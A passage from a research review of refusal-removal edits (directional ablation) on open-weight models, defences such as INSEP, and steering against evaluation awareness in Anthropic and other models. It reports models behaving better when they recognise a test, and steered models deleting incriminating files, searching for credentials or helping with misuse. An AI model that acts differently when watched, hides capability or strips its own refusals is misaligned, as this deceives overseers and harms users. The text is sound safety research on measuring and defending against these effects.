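| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% | 5% → 4% |
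| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72% → 88% | 25% → 42% | 5% → 19% |

After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below those of the older models to 37 points above. Much of this range could be due to chance, because the search for an edit is partly random. When Young repeated the search on the small pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points, and in one case by 25.

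The standard deviation of a single run was about 9.2 points, so that of the difference between two runs is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, and that of the average of three such differences is 13/√3, or about 7.5. OLMo's increase of 37 points is about five standard deviations, Qwen's 11 points are about one and a half, and Gemma's 5 points are less than one. The small pair's increase also stood out on this calculation, but not when Young assumed that chance has most influence at middling refusal rates. OLMo's stood out under both assumptions, though not at the most pessimistic estimate of the variation. The variation was estimated on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, so the estimate may not hold for the larger ones.

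A newer model may also refuse more after removal because it refused more to begin with. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused 18 points more than the older one before removal and 1 point less afterwards, so removal reduced refusal more in the newer model. The two OLMo models started within a point of each other, so stronger initial refusal can't explain the difference between them after removal. A second judge put that difference at 32 points.

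The results also depended on the choice of test requests. Gemma's small increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, on which the newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one. On the other 772 requests, all from public benchmarks, the newer model kept 7 points less.

The newer OLMo model lost its advantage under the broader edit, after which both releases rarely refused. The rates in the table also don't measure how much refusal would remain after a determined attack. Publicly shared edited copies of the newer OLMo and the newer large Qwen refused only 0.7% and 1.4% of the same requests, and their average capability scores stayed within a point of the originals'.

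### Why the newer OLMo model kept more refusal

Young did not measure self-repair, so the OLMo result has several possible explanations:

- Refusal may use more directions in the newer model. Labunets found that varied refusal openings can have this effect in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, but Young did not measure how widely the signal was spread in these two.
- Later layers may restore more of what the edit removes, as they do when researchers ablate parts of a base model.
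- The architecture may blunt the edit. Both OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets part of the deleted direction through. Correcting one method for this lowered refusal by 7.5 points in the newer model and 3 in the older one. The gap between them was still 57 points, down from 61, so the leak explains little of the difference for that method. Young did not correct the other methods.
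- The estimated direction may be less accurate for the newer model, for example because the prompts used to find it also differ in topic or style.
- The post-training recipe may have changed. The developers could have used training that makes refusal survive ablation, or tuned the newer model on the public benchmarks in the test.

The broader edit's success shows that the newer OLMo model doesn't resist every edit. But such an edit could overcome either a widely spread signal or a backup that becomes active after damage, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The single-layer ablation suggested earlier for latent adversarial training would be a more direct test. If later layers restored more of the direction in the newer model than in the older one, that would support the self-repair explanation.

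### Safety training during pretraining

Refusal might be harder to remove if a model learns about safety during pretraining and not only afterwards. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One version was trained on an unfiltered mixture, and the others combined up to four safety measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe text as educational material, tagging harmful text, and adding example refusals. The team gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after removing a single direction.

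Before the edit, the version trained with only filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version, but the edit removed many of those refusals. A high initial refusal rate was therefore a poor predictor of how many refusals would remain. Adding either tags or example refusals reduced the loss, and the version that combined all four methods lost the least. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety is more robust when training spreads it over several signals.

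The evidence is limited. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The paper also describes refusal-only training as the most fragile, but none of the six versions used example refusals without also using filtering and rewriting, so the paper doesn't directly test that claim.

The study may also have estimated the refusal direction incorrectly. As the paper describes it, the procedure subtracts each group's own average before looking for the strongest direction. That removes the difference between the averages, which normally defines the refusal direction. A model could therefore keep refusing because the edit missed its refusal signal, and this may be why Qwen3 lost no refusals in the study. Glass and colleagues' edit removed most of Qwen3-14B's refusals, so the Qwen3 family isn't immune to such edits.

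### Making the refusal direction uninformative

Like the decoys and aliases in the previous section, the method in *INSEP*, by a team at J.P. Morgan, spoils the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. It fine-tunes a model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. The measure it reduces is separability:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two groups. Suppose the averages are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5. Then d is 4/1 = 4. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 and leaves the variances alone, d falls to 0.04. The model can't lower d by shrinking all its activations, because halving them divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by four.

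Erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests altogether would also erase refusal, since a model has to tell them apart to know which to refuse. The training loss therefore has three more terms:

L = λ₁ · d/d₀ + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄P,

where d₀ is the separability before training and the λs are weights. R is high if the model loses its original refusals, C if it loses its original helpful answers, and P if it fails to refuse after a compliant opening. At each step, the method recomputes the direction and trains on the requests that are currently easiest to separate. The model must go on treating the two kinds of request differently, but in a form that a comparison of averages doesn't reveal.

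In Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the averages for harmful and harmless requests fell from 2.13 to 0.09, and the spread of each group along the direction grew from 0.39 to 1.33. A simple linear classifier could still separate the two groups almost perfectly. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the groups differ by 0.1 on axis A, where each varies by only 0.01, so A separates them easily. On axis B they don't differ on average, but each group varies by 3. With 200 requests of each kind, chance produces a difference of about 3 × √(2/200) = 0.3 on axis B. The attacker therefore estimates the difference between the groups as roughly (0.1, 0.3), and removing that direction takes away only a tenth of a refusal signal that lies along A.

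The team also tried removing the classifier's direction. A separate classifier scored how far the answers complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. In the undefended model, removing the direction raised this harm score from 0.08 to 0.40, less than the 0.54 reached by ordinary directional ablation. In the defended model, the score was about 0.04 after removing the classifier's direction and 0.03 after ordinary ablation. The classifier's direction already separated the requests in the first layer, before the model could have computed whether to refuse, so it probably reflects the content of the requests more than whether the model will refuse them.

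*INSEP* doesn't identify what carries refusal in the defended model. If an edit mostly misses the refusal signal, later layers have little to repair, so the method can work without any compensation. The experiments don't show whether later layers also restore the small part that the edit removes.

### A comparison of seven defences

The INSEP paper compares its method with six others on eight models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the six, latent adversarial training (LAT), ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases, are described in the previous section. The other two are representation rerouting, which redirects the activations that lead to harmful answers, and Booster, which aims to stop harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks edited the weights, and the other supplied a compliant opening for the model's answer. Most combinations had three training seeds and three attack seeds.

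Harm alone would have produced a misleading ranking, because a harm classifier also counts gibberish and evasive answers as safe. The team therefore scored coherence (whether the text is well formed) and directness (whether it answers the request), as well as the share of harmless requests that the model refused:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, K/K₀),

where K is the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test and K₀ is the undefended model's. Taking the minimum stops good results on one measure from hiding a failure on another.

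With LAT, for example, Llama-3.2-1B had an average harm of only 0.003, but it refused about 87% of harmless requests and kept 66% of its accuracy on the knowledge test. Its score was therefore 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087, far below the undefended model's 0.376. On Gemma-2-2B, refusal aliases brought harm down to 0.007, but only 17% of the answers were direct.

| Defence | Average harm | Score, averaging the attacks | Score, strongest attack | Worst behaviour score on any model |
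| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| LAT | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. Against the strongest attack, it came first on every model except Mistral-7B, where representation rerouting narrowly beat it. INSEP was the only method with a training term specifically for compliant openings, which gave it an advantage against one of the five attacks. With that attack excluded, it still scored 0.79 to ART's 0.54.

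Several other defences held against one edit but failed against a broader or better-tuned one. With ART on Qwen2.5-7B, harm was 0.16 when the attack removed one estimated direction and 0.60 when it searched over many versions of the edit. LAT's average harm ranged from 0.04 to 0.51 across the weight edits. Either defence could have looked strong or weak if tested against only one of these attacks.

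On average, ReFAT did worse than no defence, although Yu and colleagues had reported large gains from it. The INSEP team retrained every defence with default settings, on mostly different models and against stronger attacks, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. When the team tuned five of the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, some of the other defences improved considerably, but none reached the score INSEP got with default settings.

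INSEP also has limits. When an attacker searched more widely for the direction in Llama-3.2-1B, worst-case harm rose from 0.15 in the main tests to 0.33. Extending the training to cover the wider search lowered it to 0.13. The attackers' prompts came largely from the same public collections as the training data, although harm stayed at 0.03 in one check with an unrelated collection. The tests did not include attackers who optimise a new direction against the defended model. INSEP also did not protect against fine-tuning. After a short run on harmful data, harm was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without any defence.

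### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

The attacks above all target refusal, but vectors unrelated to refusal can weaken it too. They should have little effect on it if models offset disturbances in general. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that adding random vectors raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2 and 27%, depending on the model. The later conference version gives a lower range of 1 to 13% and reports that harmless sparse autoencoder latents have a comparable effect. For example, a latent for Portugal made Llama-3.1-8B write in Portuguese and also answer some requests that it normally refuses.

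In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and the refusal direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Unless the random vector is very long, it therefore probably doesn't cause compliance by pushing directly against refusal. The models still didn't answer most harmful requests, so they may tolerate such disturbances to some extent. But some of the unanswered requests could have produced incoherent text, which a compliance rate doesn't distinguish from a refusal.

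Steering with vectors for ordinary traits can affect a model's refusals much more when someone is also trying to jailbreak it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six chat models with vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026). With simple jailbreak prompts, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Without such prompts, the changes were usually below 15 points. The three largest Qwen models changed more than the smallest one.

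In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on safety. But removing the overlapping part reduced the average effect in those models by only about 15 to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal also depends on other directions, or that later layers turn what remains of the vector back into a change along the refusal direction. In the second case, the later layers would be passing the disturbance on, which is the opposite of compensating for it.

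*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It uses optimisation to find the harmful component of a steering vector, and reports that removing it restores safety with little loss of the intended effect. The standard refusal direction may therefore be the wrong component to remove.

Steering a model towards a particular output format can weaken refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models towards JSON, a structured data format. This raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B, but it also made harmful requests more likely to succeed across the three models. A second vector, for compliance, had the same side effect, which is less surprising because the team derived it by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. In some cases, steering combined with automated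 jailbreaks succeeded on nearly 99% of harmful requests.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss to the first few tokens. Steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and the model then continues from whatever opening it wrote. This agrees with the earlier finding on refusal basins, where moving the activation at the first token was enough to change the rest of the answer. An overseer who steers a model for one purpose should therefore recheck its refusals with the steering vector applied.

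### What a defender can infer from a failed attack

A successful attack proves that someone can remove a model's refusals, but a failed one is harder to interpret. After one direction-based edit, the newer Gemma model still refused 90% of harmful requests, about the same as before, but after the broader edit it refused under 1%. An auditor who tried only the first edit would have called the model robust. When an attack fails, the edit may have missed the refusal signal, the search may have failed by chance, or the architecture may have let the signal through despite the edit. An attack can also appear to fail because it broke the model.

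Young recommends that an audit include at least one direction-based and one broader method, two or more random seeds, test requests from several sources, two automatic judges and a capability check. Young also recommends that people label a sample of the answers, especially those on which the judges disagree. Refusal rates based on counting refusal phrases matched the main judge's on average, but differed by a mean of 7 points for individual edited models. Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a second classifier rated only about 75% of non-refusals as harmful.

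If a model passes all these tests, the defender can conclude that attacks of these kinds, at this level of effort, don't work well on it. Passing doesn't show that the model repairs itself, because that requires measuring how later layers respond to the edit. The tests also don't cover attackers who fine-tune the model or develop a better method later, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

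## Steering in the safety evaluation of frontier models

Evaluators make the same kinds of edits as attackers, but for a different purpose. To find out whether a model will misbehave, evaluators often stage a situation, such as giving it access to a company inbox where it could easily delete incriminating files. If the model recognises the situation as a test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Some evaluators therefore steer against evaluation awareness by subtracting a vector that represents being in a test, then check whether the model still behaves well. If the model compensates for the subtraction, the test remains biased, and evaluators may not notice.

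### Why evaluators steer

Models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, simple classifiers trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B separated evaluation prompts from real deployment prompts and correctly classified current safety tests as tests.

A model's measured safety can rise or fall when it recognises that it is being tested. Ram Bharadwaj summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention being in a test more often and that this inflates their measured safety. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model may instead comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real will follow.

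More realistic tests would reduce evaluation awareness, and sometimes a small change is enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions (instructions about the model's own thinking) from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable open-weight models. But some dangers are hard to stage plausibly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, gives the example of a user asking a procurement assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. The model showed more awareness on every measure as scenarios became more suspicious. Steering offers a way to test models on such scenarios despite their implausibility.

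### A test with a known answer

Evaluators usually can't check whether steering has worked, because they don't know how the model would have behaved in deployment. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, got around this by planting a behaviour. They chose Python type hints, optional labels that give the type of each variable in a program, and trained a model in two steps:

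1. They continued its pretraining on two sets of documents. One set described the model as using type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. The other described it as knowing that a certain cue always means it is in a test.
2. They used expert iteration, which trains a model on selected examples of its own output, to make it write type hints in evaluation settings.

Hua and colleagues' trained model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment. When they steered it against evaluation awareness, it behaved in evaluation as it did in deployment. They had computed the steering vector from the original model, before either training step, so the vector could not have encoded the planted behaviour.

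This is the best positive control available because the right answer is known in advance. It also shows that a vector from an earlier version of a model can still work after training has changed how the model acts in tests. This is useful to evaluators who doubt that the direction can be estimated cleanly from the final version.

The result still covers only one harmless, planted habit. Awareness that develops over full post-training may rely on more directions than awareness learned from two sets of documents. The training also gave the model no reason to resist steering. Hua and colleagues therefore show that the method can work, but an evaluator can't assume that it worked on a different model.

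### Results from Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an experiment with 100 staged scenarios. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it seemed to be in a test in over 80% of the scenarios, and it misbehaved in none. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts in which one prompt described a fictional scenario or a test and the other described a real scenario or an ordinary conversation.

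Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the misbehaviour rate, usually to 1–5% and at most to 8–9%. Ten random latents of the same length had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misbehaviour. If each random latent was tested on all 100 scenarios, there was no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, so general disturbance is a poor explanation for a rate of 8–9%. The control is weaker evidence about the four prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers did not equalise their lengths.

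In one scenario, suppressing a prompt-pair vector led the model to delete incriminating files that it had previously refused to delete. The model had not mentioned a test when it refused, so unstated awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may simply have impaired its reasoning.

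In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases. In a test about financial crimes, it stayed at zero. In an earlier version of the model, almost every vector reduced stated awareness of being tested to zero, and misbehaviour rose further than in the final version. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that later training also improved it in other ways. However, if the final version compensated for the vectors, so that they removed a smaller share of its awareness, its behaviour would have changed less even without a real improvement.

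Anthropic used four prompt-pair vectors for Claude Opus 4.6 and three for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The control vectors came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The main test was an automated audit, in which another model sets up scenarios, talks to the model being tested and scores its behaviour. The table gives steering strength as a multiple of the average activation length in the middle layer.

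| Model | Strength | Stated awareness | Misbehaviour | Control vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, staged scenarios | tuned for each experiment | fell with all 14 vectors | 0%, rising to at most 8–9% | smaller fall in awareness, no misbehaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.6, audits | 0.1 | fell mainly with one of four vectors | rose moderately with that vector | much smaller effects |
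| Claude Mythos Preview, audits | 0.1 | fell with all three vectors | rose moderately | smaller or no clear effects |
| Claude Mythos 5, audits | 0.01 | fell clearly with one of three vectors | rose clearly with that vector | comparable or smaller rise |

In Opus 4.6, the vector that worked contrasted a simulated test conversation with an ordinary one. Suppressing it mostly made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and sycophancy. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change, so the researchers found no sign that the model was hiding its ability.

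Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than ordinary tests suggest, or it may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, which it would also do in deployment.

Anthropic reports that outside researchers found the vector may also make a model more conversational and friendly, and that its own internal experiments supported this. A friendlier model might well help more with misuse, and more help with misuse was the main effect in Opus 4.6.

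In Mythos Preview, cooperation with misuse again increased the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but none exceeded 4 out of 10, even with steering.

The Mythos 5 result is the hardest to interpret because the control vectors also raised misbehaviour, in some cases about as much as the best evaluation vector, without consistently changing the model's stated awareness of being tested. The test-versus-conversation vector, the most effective one in Opus 4.6, had no effect distinguishable from the controls. But it was applied at a tenth of the strength used in Opus 4.6, so the null result could mean that the steering was too weak, that Mythos 5 represents tests differently or that its later layers offset the vector.

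In the conversations where steering had the largest effect, Mythos 5 often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may help the model act on its concerns more than it helps the model notice them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 analyses internal states with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, and reports no steering in that analysis. In some conversations, the descriptions suggest that an early version of the model recognised a refusal test and complied anyway. Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, so removing it won't always make behaviour worse.

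### Awareness the model doesn't mention

An evaluator most needs to remove a model's awareness of being tested, whether or not the model states it, but stated awareness is easier to count. To measure unstated awareness in Opus 4.6 during the blackmail test, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer as aware if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness and substantially reduced unstated awareness, but the rate of unstated awareness remained fairly high.

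False alarms could account for part of that rate. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 1% of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of answers from a model with no awareness. The blackmail scenario is also contrived, so the oracle might infer a test from the activations even if the model did not. Real deployment conversations provide a baseline. With a related tool, Anthropic found unstated awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions with Mythos Preview. In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, most of it unstated. But coding sessions are less dramatic than the audits, so they may produce fewer false alarms.

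Anthropic compared three measures of whether Mythos 5 recognized that it was being tested: written descriptions of its activations, simple classifiers, and the model's answers when asked afterwards how realistic the situation seemed. All three distinguished audits from real use, but they correlated only weakly with each other. They may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be mostly noise.

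Experiments on other models suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can change without a matching change in how often it mentions the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used a model fine-tuned to behave differently in tests. It split the activation direction that separates tests from deployment into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing an action. Steering along a recognition direction made the model act more as it does in tests, but the model did not mention a test proportionally more often. Unstated awareness can therefore change behaviour, at least in a model trained this way.

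In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with a set of safety prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Steering that removes half of all mentions of a test may therefore lower compliance if it removes only those about following instructions, or raise it if it removes only those about boundaries, which could lead to opposite conclusions about safety.

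It isn't clear how much the statement itself matters. The Qwen study inserted openings of both kinds into the model's reasoning, and 10 of 11 shifted compliance in the expected direction. But Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing such sentences partway through the reasoning had little effect on open-weight models. Where the sentences were placed could explain the difference, since a model's course of action may already be set by the middle of its reasoning. In either case, an evaluator can't treat the absence of any mention of tests as proof that steering worked.

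### How compensation would bias a result

A simple calculation shows how large the bias could be. Let a be the strength of the recognition that influences behaviour, where 1 is its value in an unsteered test and 0 its value in deployment. Assume that misbehaviour falls in a straight line as a rises. The evaluator chooses a vector that should bring a down to 0, but the model offsets a share c of it, so a only falls to c. The measured rate is then

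M(steered) = M(test) + (1 − c) · [M(deployment) − M(test)],

where M is the rate of misbehaviour. If a model never misbehaves in the test but would do so 10% of the time in deployment, and it offsets 70% of the vector, the steered test shows 3%. An evaluator who knows c can divide 3% by 0.3 and recover the true figure. One who doesn't know it might report 3%.

McGrath and colleagues measured the 70% share for deleted layers in a base model. Nobody has measured c for evaluation awareness in a frontier model.

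The error can be worse if the model misbehaves only when a is below some threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a would still be too high in this example, at 0.7, and the evaluator would see no misbehaviour from a model that misbehaves in deployment.

Different causes would leave different traces as the evaluator increases the strength:

| What limits or distorts the effect | Expected result of a stronger push | Likely mistake |
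| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing response | misbehaviour rises roughly in proportion | reporting too low a rate |
| Redundancy (other directions also carry the recognition) | mentions of a test disappear, behaviour hardly changes | concluding that awareness doesn't matter |
| Basin | little change, then a sudden one | stopping before the change |
| Recovery from the text | the effect fades during a long conversation | judging only the average |
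| Active compensation | resistance grows beyond what the standing response predicts | extrapolating from weak steering |
| Damage to the model | gibberish, refusals or careless actions | mistaking damage for good or bad character |

Redundancy would be consistent with the Opus 4.6 blackmail result, in which unstated awareness of being tested remained after the model had almost stopped stating it. A steering vector can suppress the sentence "this looks like a test" without removing whatever makes the model cautious. If redundancy is the cause, steering more strongly with the same vector wouldn't help, and the evaluator would need to suppress several directions together.

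Staged scenarios carry a particular risk that the model will recover from steering by using the text, because the evidence of a test stays in the prompt. Each time the model reads an implausible email, it can again infer that it is being tested, even if nothing inside the model opposes the steering vector.

A model might also notice the steering itself. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises this concern about the Opus 4.6 experiments. Detection could bias an evaluation even if the model doesn't resist the steering, since a model that notices an edit to its activations has a new reason to suspect that it is being tested.

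### Checks an evaluator can run

Steering experiments need to test several strengths. A single strength can't distinguish an intervention that is too weak from one that the model compensates for, and it can suggest the wrong direction of effect. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials that nobody had given it. Anthropic steered it with a latent for unsafe and risky code. Suppressing the latent stopped the search, because the model no longer considered it and kept to ordinary methods. Amplifying the latent moderately also reduced the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

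In some other scenarios, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, but stronger amplification reduced it. The researchers think the latent represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. If so, the reversal can be explained without compensation. An evaluator who tested only one strength could conclude that the latent promotes the action (at a moderate strength) or protects against it (at the highest).

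Some steering vectors have no useful strength. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* found that steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B could not bring the targeted behaviour close to zero at any strength without breaking many responses. Evaluators should report how many answers broke at each strength, because filtering them out can change the measured rate of misbehaviour. If 7 of 100 runs show misbehaviour and a filter removes 30 others as gibberish, the reported rate rises from 7% to 10%.

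The random control vectors should have the same length as the real vector and act on the same layers and tokens. An evaluator should compare the real vector's effect with the controls' effect as well as with the unsteered model. If the real vector raises misbehaviour by 6 percentage points and the controls raise it by 4 on average, only the 2-point difference is evidence about evaluation awareness.

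A handful of controls is not enough, because with only five, a real vector that is no different from the controls still has a 1 in 6 chance of beating them all. With three evaluation vectors and five controls, as in the Mythos 5 experiment, the chance that one of the three ranks first is 3 in 8. An evaluator needs 19 controls to reduce the chance for a single vector to 5%, though the size of the differences can provide further evidence.

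A classifier applied at the steered layer can indicate that steering worked simply because the evaluator changed the classifier's input. If it scores an activation h as w·h and the evaluator subtracts the steering vector v scaled by α, the score changes by −α(w·v), whatever the model does afterwards. The evaluator should therefore measure activations at a later layer, preferably with a tool that wasn't used to find the vector.

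A reading at a later layer still includes the subtraction, because the residual stream carries it forward. The evaluator can add back everything subtracted up to that layer before taking the reading, which leaves the model's own response. If later layers write the recognition of a test back in, the corrected reading will be higher than the reading from an unsteered run on the same text. This correction would be especially useful where researchers steer at many layers and leave no unsteered layer to read.

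**A planted behaviour.** Hua and colleagues' design could also serve as a calibration test for a frontier model. The developer would train a harmless habit into a copy, then apply the same vector at the same strength and calculate

recovery = [B(test) − B(steered)] / [B(test) − B(deployment)],

where B is how often the habit appears. If the copy shows the habit 90% of the time in tests, 20% in deployment and 34% in steered tests, recovery is 56/70, or 80%. A recovery near zero would mean that a null result on the real safety test says little. A high recovery is weaker evidence, because the real behaviour may depend on directions that the planted habit doesn't use.

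Vectors should be checked this way again on each new model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four vectors from Anthropic's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, the most evaluation-aware open-weight model in its survey. Only the vector contrasting fictional and real scenarios transferred, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. With either vector, a change in harm therefore can't be attributed to awareness alone.

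Sample size limits all these checks. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate under steering could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 50 runs, it could be as high as about 6%.

### Steering as a safeguard during use

Developers can also leave steering on while people use a model. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They told the models in system prompts to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion throughout each answer.

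They compared ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token, with two methods that first check where a token's activation lies along the direction. Let v be the direction, with length 1, let ρ = v·h be the token's position along it, and let m be the boundary between good and bad behaviour. Both methods leave the token alone unless ρ is below m. If it is, they apply

target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v,

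mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

The target method moves every such token to a fixed position s. The mirror method reflects it across the boundary when α is 1, so tokens that are further from the boundary get a larger push. In this example, bad answers average −2 and good ones 4, the boundary is 1, and s is 4:

| Token's position before | Ordinary steering (adds 6) | Target | Mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
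| −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary steering pushes a token that was already fine far outside the usual range, while the other two methods leave it unchanged. All three methods largely restored the intended behaviour, but ordinary steering reduced general ability the most and caused the most repetition in long conversations. The target method also reduced Llama's general ability when steering towards honesty, because neutral text often fell near or below the boundary.

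The target method has another advantage if a model compensates, because it measures each activation before correcting it. If earlier layers or the preceding text shift the activation away from the target, the method applies a larger correction. Later layers can still offset that correction.

The improvement lasted through conversations of five turns for honesty and ten for compassion, with little sign of growing resistance. However, an honest answer doesn't contain the kind of obvious mistake that made Llama-3.3-70B restart its off-topic answers.

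The direction also worked after further training. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Using a vector from the original model, the target method raised the score to 79.4% and the mirror method to 74.6%. Like Hua and colleagues' result, this suggests that a vector extracted before ordinary fine-tuning can still work afterwards. The steered model also scored well above the original, so steering did more than reverse the fine-tuning. That helps if steering is used as a safeguard, but it would lead an evaluator to overestimate how honest the model normally is.

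Honesty steering can also help auditors. In a benchmark where models hide behaviours from an investigator, an investigator given the two new methods found about 80 to 90% of the behaviours, compared with about 40% using the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool.

Steering is also hard to judge from outside when users aren't told about it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to use steering and other measures to limit the model's help with developing frontier AI, without telling users. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objects to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company changed the policy within 48 hours, after widespread criticism. It now visibly routes such requests to a less capable model. Compensation would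 make hidden steering even harder to judge, since a user who gets a slightly worse answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or partly offset an edit.

### Protecting a model from attackers but not from overseers

Training that protects refusal from attackers might also block authorised steering, since the model can't distinguish an attacker's edit from an overseer's. The results described earlier for defences such as ReFAT, DeepRefusal and INSEP cover attacks, harmless requests and general ability, but not whether an overseer could still steer the defended models for other purposes. The closest evidence is the resistance reported in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, but it concerns only the refusal vector used in training.

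The conflict is greatest in tests of misuse. Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview mainly made the models more cooperative with harmful requests. A defence that preserves refusal under internal edits could cancel this effect. The evaluator would then see no change and might conclude that the model refuses as reliably in deployment as in tests, although the result would only be evidence about the defence. Nobody edits the activations in deployment, so training against edits may not help if the model fails to refuse there because the situation doesn't look like a test.

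One reply is to protect the model selectively. A developer could train it to keep refusing when someone removes the refusal direction, and also to keep responding normally to a list of approved vectors. The training loss might be

L = L(defence) + λD,

where D measures how differently the original and defended models answer under the same approved vector, and λ sets how much this matters. To test the result, the developer could measure attack success and recovery of a planted behaviour before and after training. If attack success fell from 90% to 10% while recovery went from 80% to 75%, the protection would be selective. If recovery also fell to 20%, the defence would have made the model harder to evaluate.

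Selective protection has a limit when the weights are public, because an attacker can use any vector that still works. If suppressing evaluation awareness weakens refusal, a vector kept effective for evaluators also lets attackers weaken refusal. The developer would have to choose between supporting evaluation and preventing this attack, or give evaluators a separate copy without the defence. That copy may not behave like the released model.

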